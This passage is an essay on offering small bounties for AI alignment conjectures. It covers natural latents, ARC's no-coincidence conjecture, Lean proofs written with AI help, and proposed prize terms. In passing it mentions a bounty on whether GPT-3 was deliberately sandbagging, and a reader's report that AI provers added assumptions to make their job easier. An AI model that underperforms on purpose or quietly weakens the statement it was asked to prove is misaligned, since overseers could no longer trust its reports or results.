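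The proof began by drawing a new latent at random, using only one of the observations, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), a companion post, claimed that the error in the other condition could grow at most ninefold. Wentworth and Lorell measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one probability distribution as if it came from another. KL divergences are hard to combine because they do not obey the triangle inequality (the divergence from A to C can exceed the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C). Wentworth and Lorell therefore replaced the latent with a blank most of the time, which made the errors tiny, and then used an approximation that treats tiny KL divergences as squared distances.

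Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the sponsors' announcement came first, so they decided to study the proof and improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found that the approximation was invalid. The approximation requires the two distributions to agree closely on every outcome, and adding blanks doesn't bring them closer in that sense. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.4, the second is still twice the first after both are divided by a thousand.

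Gillen and Harwood also had a case in which the error grew more than tenfold. They had spent a full day suspecting a rounding error, and Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar cases for that reason. It was an understandable mistake, since one of the examples uses probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰. Further work showed the error could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell checked the finding and posted updates as they went. Early on, they put the chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%.

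They then considered changing how they measured approximation. On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved the failed step using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This divergence never exceeds one bit, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how errors from successive steps accumulate. Under this measure the errors after redrawing are at most five times the sum of the original ones. Lorell wasn't sure whether to move the whole theory to the new measure, and the theorem he eventually proved used the old one.

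The flaw invalidated the proof but did not disprove the conjecture. In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood reported that in all their numerical searches the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They nearly had a proof for the simplest case, in which both observations are yes-or-no variables with even odds, and they suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the general question within a year or two. A grant from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, rather than the $500, paid for Harwood's part of this work.

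They had also tried a more direct approach, hoping to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of a constant latent, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂, which are always available. A commenter gave a counterexample. If two strings of bits share their first half and are otherwise random, the shared half is a perfect natural latent, while each of those three latents has an error equal to the length of the shared half.

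### The proof in Lean

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof. He had spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write formal statements and prove them in Lean. The theorem says there is a constant C such that, for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error (the three errors added together) at most C times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

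He didn't write the proof out in prose, remarking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company", and he hadn't examined its workings closely. Readers worried that the models might have proved something other than what he intended. One of them, who had already written the conjecture in Lean independently and without AI, adapted Lorell's proof to that version and ran it through Comparator, the checking program that Epoch AI uses in its benchmark. Another commenter's experience suggests why the Lean check was needed. This person had pressed Anthropic's Claude Fable for about three weeks to prove a similar result, but the model repeatedly found and fixed flaws in its own argument, and the commenter gave up because they couldn't tell how much of the proof was real.

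A factor of 1771 is too large to be useful for the coins. The label's errors add up to about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 1,771 bits, while a constant latent already has a total error of nearly three bits. The theorem is useful only when the stochastic errors are very small, where it shows that the deterministic errors must shrink in proportion. If the factor were about 2, as the numerical searches suggest, the guarantee for the coins would be about two bits, which is better than the constant latent.

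Other people soon lowered the constant with AI help, first to 698 and later to 96. One contributor posted a Lean proof that it can't be below about 1.95, and used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations. Lorell wants the constant to be as small as possible, because he expects a nearly tight proof to reveal more about why the theorem is true.

Claude Opus 5 also disproved a stronger version that the same contributor preferred, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ an unreliable report of it. A stochastic latent that reveals the toss 1% of the time and is otherwise blank mediates 1% better than a constant, with a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal the toss at random 1% of the time. The constant narrowly fails the mediation requirement, and every other deterministic latent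 has at least a hundred times the redundancy error of the stochastic one. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem by letting small losses in one condition offset gains in another.

The sponsors don't seem to have paid the $500 to anyone. If an outsider had produced the 1771 proof, the sponsors would have had to decide whether such a large constant counted as "roughly ε". It is also unclear how much the result matters to alignment. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the failed proof, they expected the theorem to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". The contributor who extended it to more observations called it a fun challenge but doubted it was particularly important to the wider research programme.

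### The largest shared piece ($500 + $500)

On 6 May 2025 the pair offered a prize for the second conjecture, which drops mediation. They call a variable a redund if it meets the two redundancy conditions to within ε, meaning that either observation alone tells you almost as much about it as both together. The conjecture says that any two observations have a maximal redund, which they nearly determine and which contains nearly all the information in any other redund. The errors must be at most a small multiple of ε. A good enough proof would also have settled the first conjecture and earned both prizes.

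In the exact case, the block's name works again. The approximate case drew doubts early on. One commenter noted that it closely resembles a long-standing information theory problem about the common information of two variables, and sketched how it could fail. If each observation consists of many independent parts, a variable that captures just one part can be a redund with a small error. A maximal redund has to capture all the parts, so its error grows with their number.

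Grisha Pochuev later posted a simpler counterexample. Let X₁ be a random string of n bits, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is entirely erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redund, since X₂ leaves only ε bits of uncertainty about it on average. Pochuev argues that a maximal redund must hold information about all n bits even when X₂ is erased, which gives an error of order nε, and this exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once n is large enough.

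The two obvious candidates both fail. A copy of X₁ has an error of nε, because X₂ loses all n bits at once. A copy of X₂ avoids this problem, but it records whether the erasure happened, which can't be determined from X₁. Its error is about ε × log(1/ε), which also exceeds any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small enough, though the ratio of the error to ε grows much more slowly.

Pochuev asked for an assessment under the terms of the bounty. The sponsors had said they might pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it "kills hope" of any similar theorem. That is hard to judge here because the argument, if correct, refutes the conjecture as they stated it, but might not refute a version that allowed the extra logarithm. It isn't clear whether the sponsors have ruled on it.

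### A conjecture without a bounty

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* contains a conjecture at least as precise as any of these, but ARC doesn't seem to have offered a bounty for it. The idea comes from Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's work depends on something similar being true of neural networks. If a network has a striking regularity, such as never taking a certain harmful action, ARC hopes there is an explanation short enough to write down and check.

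The conjecture replaces networks with reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. Say that a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. You would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

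ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit together with a string of advice and accepts or rejects the pair, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the algorithm accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation. For example, a circuit might have property P because it always flips the last bit, and the advice could contain that fact. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since the algorithm may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. An algorithm that accepted every circuit would meet the first condition but fail the second.

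Proving the conjecture would require finding such an algorithm and showing that it works for every circuit with property P, whatever the reason the circuit has it. An outright disproof would also show that P ≠ NP, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could test for the property directly, and almost no random circuit would pass. A realistic negative answer would therefore have to rest on an unproved assumption, as ARC had allowed for its matrix questions.

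The conjecture has attracted some work without a prize. In 2025 John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, with suitable activation functions, the outputs of wide, randomly initialised neural networks are nearly independent. They proposed replacing the conjecture's random circuits with such networks, which would bring it closer to the systems ARC wants to explain.

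## Which features of Erdős's prizes carry over to alignment conjectures?

The argument from precedent is simple. Erdős attached small sums to precise questions, strangers answered many of them, and some of the answers changed mathematics. Alignment theory has precise questions too, so small sums should work there. For this to follow, alignment bounties have to share the conditions that Erdős's prizes enjoyed:

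1. Somebody who doesn't share the author's outlook can settle the question.
2. An answer is cheap to check.
3. The author's standing makes the price informative.
4. A field exists that will use the answer.
5. There are many questions, so most of them can fail.
6. Somebody keeps the list and pays for decades.

The argument also depends on the sponsor wanting the answer itself, which is nearly always true for an Erdős problem but often isn't for an alignment conjecture.

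### Can a stranger settle it?

Solvers of Erdős's problems didn't have to agree with him about anything, and an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture he had believed for fifty years. The alignment bounties had nearly the same advantage. ARC paid for facts about matrices, which hold whether or not its plan for understanding neural networks is a good one.

Wentworth and Lorell stated their conditions in diagrams that few mathematicians use, but other people soon translated them. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates one of their main theorems without the diagrams, and a contestant translated the redundancy condition. That condition compares the true distribution of X₁, X₂ and Γ with one in which Γ depends on X₁ only through X₂. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log [P(Γ | X₁, X₂) / P(Γ | X₂)], which is the definition of the conditional mutual information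 I(X₁; Γ | X₂). After that, anyone trained in information theory could work on the problem without being interested in AI.

It was harder to tell strangers what would count as success. The sponsors wanted an error of "roughly" ε, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* aims for a "reasonably small" number "for some definition of 'reasonably small'". The sponsors' hunches also influenced the search. When a contestant tried to build the deterministic latent directly from the observations, one of the sponsors replied that he didn't expect this to work. The sponsor later wrote that he had been wrong, and the theorem Lorell proved uses that kind of latent. Bloom, writing in Alon and colleagues, thinks something similar happened with the unit distance problem, where most people probably tried to prove Erdős's conjecture because he kept repeating that it was true.

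Many alignment questions never become precise enough for a stranger to settle. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of training an AI system to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC wanted a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample", so entrants could find out whether a proposal had won only by asking ARC. ARC recommended the problem as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", whereas Erdős's problems were portable largely because people could work on them without learning how he thought.

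### Is the answer cheap to check?

Lean makes proofs easy to check in both mathematics and alignment. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods, a person still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Its author calls these a "much smaller object" than the proof, and the one that "actually encodes what I meant".

Most definitions in Erdős problems are old. Lean's library already has primes and graphs, and many people have used them. An alignment sponsor usually brings new definitions that nobody else has tested. For example, the contributor who extended Lorell's theorem to any number of observations had looked over the definitions and was happy with them, but soon noticed that the theorem covered only latents you can recover from all the observations but one. It was meant to cover latents you can recover from any single observation.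 The contributor could see the mistake and fix it, but a stranger checking the file for a prize might not have known which version was intended.

Some questions ask for an object instead of a proof, and a program can then test the object directly, though the program can be wrong. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark of open problems used a custom checking program for each problem, and in July 2026 Epoch AI had to remove two problems because their checkers would have missed correct solutions. ARC's matrix questions asked for fast algorithms, and testing an algorithm on examples can't show that it is fast and correct on every matrix, so ARC would have needed a proof as well.

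### Does the price mean anything?

Bloom still uses prize money as "one rough way to quantify the interest" Erdős had in a problem. Erdős could set informative prices because he had usually tried the problems himself and knew who else had failed.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for each of their conjectures. One took them more than a year to prove, and the other ran into a plausible counterexample. Readers could not have predicted either outcome from the equal prices. One reader asked how hard they expected the second problem to be and how hard they had tried to solve it, and wondered whether they were withholding this to avoid discouraging people.

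A sponsor can publish how many weeks they have spent on a conjecture and which approaches failed. A solver will learn more from that than from the size of any prize.

### A small field and a short list

A whole field had been thinking about the unit distance problem when OpenAI's model settled it, and within weeks other mathematicians used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture. By contrast, Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance result, writes that his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably every problem there is short of attention. He adds that many mathematicians in the area work on "*programs*, rather than *problems*".

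Alignment theory looks more like Litt's area than like combinatorics. ARC works on heuristic estimators and Wentworth and Lorell on natural latents, and a theorem that helps one group may be of little use to the other. A solution is therefore useful mainly to the sponsor who asked for it. Ideas accumulate in the way Gowers describes only if many people keep running into the same difficulty.

The number of questions also matters. Erdős posed so many that some could succeed even if hundreds led nowhere. Nobody knows how often an alignment conjecture leads somewhere, but suppose it is one time in ten. A sponsor with twenty conjectures would then have an 88% chance of at least one success, while a sponsor with four, the number on record so far, would have a 34% chance.

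A longer list would also attract attempts by AI systems. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of them. Companies spent their own money trying to solve the problems on Bloom's list, and probably nobody would do that for four forum posts.

### Who keeps the offer alive?

Erdős's prizes are still on offer thirty years after his death because Graham and then Butler took them over, and Bloom records which problems are still open. Most alignment bounties, by contrast, are offered in forum posts that their authors edit. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell marked their first $500 offer as closed because they thought they had solved the problem themselves. When their proof failed, they added "Nope, nevermind", which left it unclear whether the offer was open again.

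Nobody centrally removes outdated alignment bounties. As of May 2025, LessWrong's page of active bounties still listed a 2020 offer of $1,000 for OpenAI to show whether GPT-3 was pretending to be stupider than it was, and a forecasting series for the third quarter of 2024.

An alignment bounty probably doesn't need to last for decades. Unlike a question about primes, which is as interesting now as it was in 1950, a question about GPT-3 lost most of its interest when better models replaced it. A sponsor needs to keep the offer clear and funded for a year or two, which is much easier than keeping the promise Graham inherited.

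### A correct proof can miss the point

Astra's disproof of Erdős's Problem #1 settled the question. Erdős asked whether certain sets exist, so nobody has to check whether anything in the world behaves like them.

An alignment conjecture stands in for a claim about AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell care about natural latents because they want to know whether a person and an AI system could translate each other's concepts. Even a perfect version of their theorem would leave several things to establish:

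- **The two minds must make the same predictions.** The theory assumes two agents who agree on the probabilities of what they will observe and differ only in the hidden variables they use to explain it. An AI system dangerous enough to worry about would probably predict some things much better than people do.
- **The concept must qualify.** Someone would have to show that a concept people care about, such as honesty or harm, meets the conditions with small errors. That is a question about people and the world, which no proof about arbitrary distributions can answer.
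- **The errors must be measured in a sensible way.** After the first proof failed, Lorell tried a different measure. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* he wrote that the pair would look for the "right" one next.
- **Somebody must be able to find the latent.** Lorell's theorem guarantees that one exists. He would still like a constructive proof, which would show how to build it.

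Any of these can fail while the theorem stays true. A refutation can likewise be correct but irrelevant to alignment. Pochuev's counterexample to the second conjecture uses a string of bits that is either copied perfectly or lost entirely. One reader had already suggested that the conjecture was too strong for arbitrary variables and should cover only those with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which the physics of our universe might favour. If that is right, the conjecture could be false in general but true of everything an AI system will observe.

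ARC's matrix questions suffered less from this because ARC wanted to decide whether to keep looking for a certain algorithm, and evidence that the problem was hard helped with that decision. The answer didn't have to be true of any AI system to be useful.

Pure mathematics has a milder version of the same problem. Bloom asks whether any given AI-generated proof has taught us something new, and for the unit distance problem his answer is "a moderated yes". He expects some people in the field to be a little disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools and the counterexample introduced none. The counterexample still established a definite fact about points in the plane.

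### Does a bounty attract the wrong work?

If what matters is a claim about AI systems, a bounty may do harm by drawing effort to whichever part of the claim someone has managed to state precisely. For example, the contributor who extended Lorell's theorem remarked on having spent "so many tokens" on it despite doubting its importance. ARC's question about ELK was much closer to what ARC cares about, but nobody could state it precisely enough to put in a Lean file.

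Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt's remark that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it, which strengthens the objection. If he is right, a bounty on a finished statement pays for the easier part of the work. AI makes this worse, since proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce and there is less evidence that good questions are too.

Disproving a conjecture, or discovering that it was misstated, is usually counted as progress, and it is often how people find the right statement. Claude Opus 5's refutation of the stronger natural-latent conjecture is a good example because it also explained why the conjecture fails. A stochastic latent can choose randomly between two deterministic ones, so it can reach any weighted average of their errors, while deterministic latents can reach only isolated points. If a deterministic latent must match the stochastic one exactly on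 mediation, a good candidate can be ruled out for narrowly missing that requirement, and those that remain can do much worse. The explanation also suggested a replacement that avoids this problem by comparing the total of the two redundancy errors and the mediation error multiplied by any fixed weight. Lorell's theorem is the case where the weight is 1.

Gillen and Harwood's discovery was a more painful kind of progress. It removed the support for a theorem that the sponsors had expected to build almost everything else on, but the sponsors found this out within weeks of publishing their paper instead of years later.

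Correcting a misstated question is progress in the research only if the sponsor had misunderstood the subject. Most of the technically correct answers that Feng and colleagues found missed Erdős's meaning, but they mainly exposed confusion over terms. ARC was only fixing a slip when a reader told Christiano that his matrix question should have given the diagonal, but it changed its mind about what was possible when Bagchi and Stavrianos showed why the demand for precision was a problem. A question isn't worth a $50 prize if the sponsor would do the same thing whether the answer was yes or no, and sponsors can check this in advance by writing down what they would do in each case.

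Bounties could still draw effort away from problems that nobody can yet state precisely, but small sums limit this risk. A $500 offer that attracts a few evenings of a stranger's time can't change a field's priorities very much, and most of the effort on natural latents came from the sponsors themselves. A $100,000 prize is a greater concern because it could change what people choose to work on for a year.

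### Terms for a $1,000 bounty

Lorell's theorem still has a gap that would suit a small bounty. The question is whether the constant can be 3. For any two observations X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, is there always a function Γ of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ 3 × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₁; Λ | X₂) + I(X₂; Λ | X₁)]?

Lorell proved this with a constant of 1771 instead of 3, and others have reduced the constant to 96. It can't go below about 1.95. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, a constant of 3 keeps the deterministic total below 9ε, which would restore the ninefold bound that the sponsors thought they had in 2025. A constant of 2 would be more useful, for example for the biased coins, but it is so close to the known limit that a counterexample with a ratio of 2.01 might refute it without teaching anyone anything. The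 sponsor should first check that nobody has already reached 3.

> **Payment.** The sponsor pays $700 to the first person or group to prove or disprove the statement. A proof with a larger constant earns nothing.

Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof in the unit distance problem, so Bloom can say "unambiguously" that the AI solved a $500 problem. Offering the same amount for both also hints that a disproof is worth trying. Gowers had thought a little about that problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Here the numerical searches all suggest that the conjecture is true, so a sponsor who paid only for a proof would reinforce a belief that might be wrong. Erdős offered less for a disproof of the happy ending conjecture, probably because a lucky search could find one. Here a counterexample above 3 would be surprising after so much searching, and would deserve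 the full sum.

The refusal to pay for near-misses follows Graham, who turned down Suk's near-miss because he wouldn't have known where to draw the line. Wentworth and Lorell asked for a bound of "roughly ε" without saying how close was close enough, so after a proof with a constant of 1771, somebody had to ask Lorell whether 500 would be materially better.

The conjecture's statement is a Lean file with a fixed version number. A proof must pass Comparator against that file. A counterexample may instead be a table of exact fractions.

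One reader of Lorell's announcement had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. Comparator catches this, and the reader used it to confirm the theorem without trusting any AI output.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, so the sponsor has no reason to turn away someone who can't write Lean. If each observation has three possible values, there are nine possible pairs and 21,147 ways to group them. Each grouping is one candidate for Γ, and a program can test them all in seconds. With four values each, there are about 10 billion groupings, which are slow but possible to test. The fractions have to be exact so that nobody can dismiss a genuine counterexample as a rounding error, as happened in 2025.

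> **Amendment.** The sponsor publishes a paragraph with the file, explaining the statement's purpose and giving three worked examples. The sponsor may correct the file only where it conflicts with the paragraph or its examples. The sponsor can't use a correction to deny the $700 to an entry received earlier, unless that entry depends on the conflict.

Everyone who argued about #124 and #741 was trying to work out what Erdős had meant, and he had died and couldn't be asked. The paragraph and the examples record what the sponsor means before any money is at stake. They protect the sponsor against an entry like the quick proof of #124, which was correct but answered an easier question. They also protect the solver, because a sponsor who dislikes a surprising counterexample can't just claim that the question was supposed to exclude it. For this conjecture, one of the examples could be the 32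 coins, with all six errors worked out.

> **Misstatement.** The first person to show that the file disagrees with the text receives $100, and the $700 stays on offer for the corrected version.

Google DeepMind's maintainers found 14 unfaithful statements among 100 that human reviewers had already passed, so this clause will probably matter. Without it, someone who spots an error has an incentive to keep quiet and submit a trivial proof. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised statements for the problems where Aletheia had answered the wrong question, which is useful work that an ordinary prize doesn't reward.

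> **AI systems.** Entrants may use any AI system. They must name it and report roughly what they spent, including on failed attempts. A named person must take responsibility for each entry.

A ban would be impossible to enforce, and it would have excluded Lorell's own proof. The report of failures addresses Tao's complaint that companies announce only their successes, and it would give the next sponsor some idea of what to offer. At about $300 an attempt, $700 covers a solver's costs only if more than two attempts in five succeed, so most entrants will probably be people with a flat-rate subscription. Feng and colleagues argue that people should always write the papers, even when AI-generated content is fully correct, because only people can take responsibility for attributing ideas properly. The same reasoning applies to claiming a prize, particularly since Aletheia's answer to #397 was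 found to resemble an old olympiad problem.

> The sponsor pays $200 for the first written explanation of the solution that a named outside reader can follow. Only the solver can claim the $200 for the first two months, and after that anyone can.

Lorell attributes the 1771 to "some gnarly black magic". He expects a nearly tight proof to show why the theorem is true, and that understanding is most of what a sponsor would be buying. Explanation can add a lot, as with the unit distance proof, where Alon and colleagues found part of the AI's argument "unnecessarily subtle" and published a simpler one. Such explanation doesn't happen by default. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* singled out an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis because human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. The clause opens to everyone after two months because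 the person who obtains a proof from a chatbot may not be able to explain it, as Price admits about his own.

> **Custody.** Somebody outside the sponsor's group holds the $1,000, decides disputes and returns whatever is left after two years. The sponsor can't win.

The Combinatorics Foundation can award all, part or none of a prize, and people accept this because Erdős's friends built up trust over decades. A new sponsor has no such record. Wentworth and Lorell acted in good faith, but they set the problem, announced that they had solved it, judged their own proof and closed the offer. Two outsiders later noticed that the proof was wrong.
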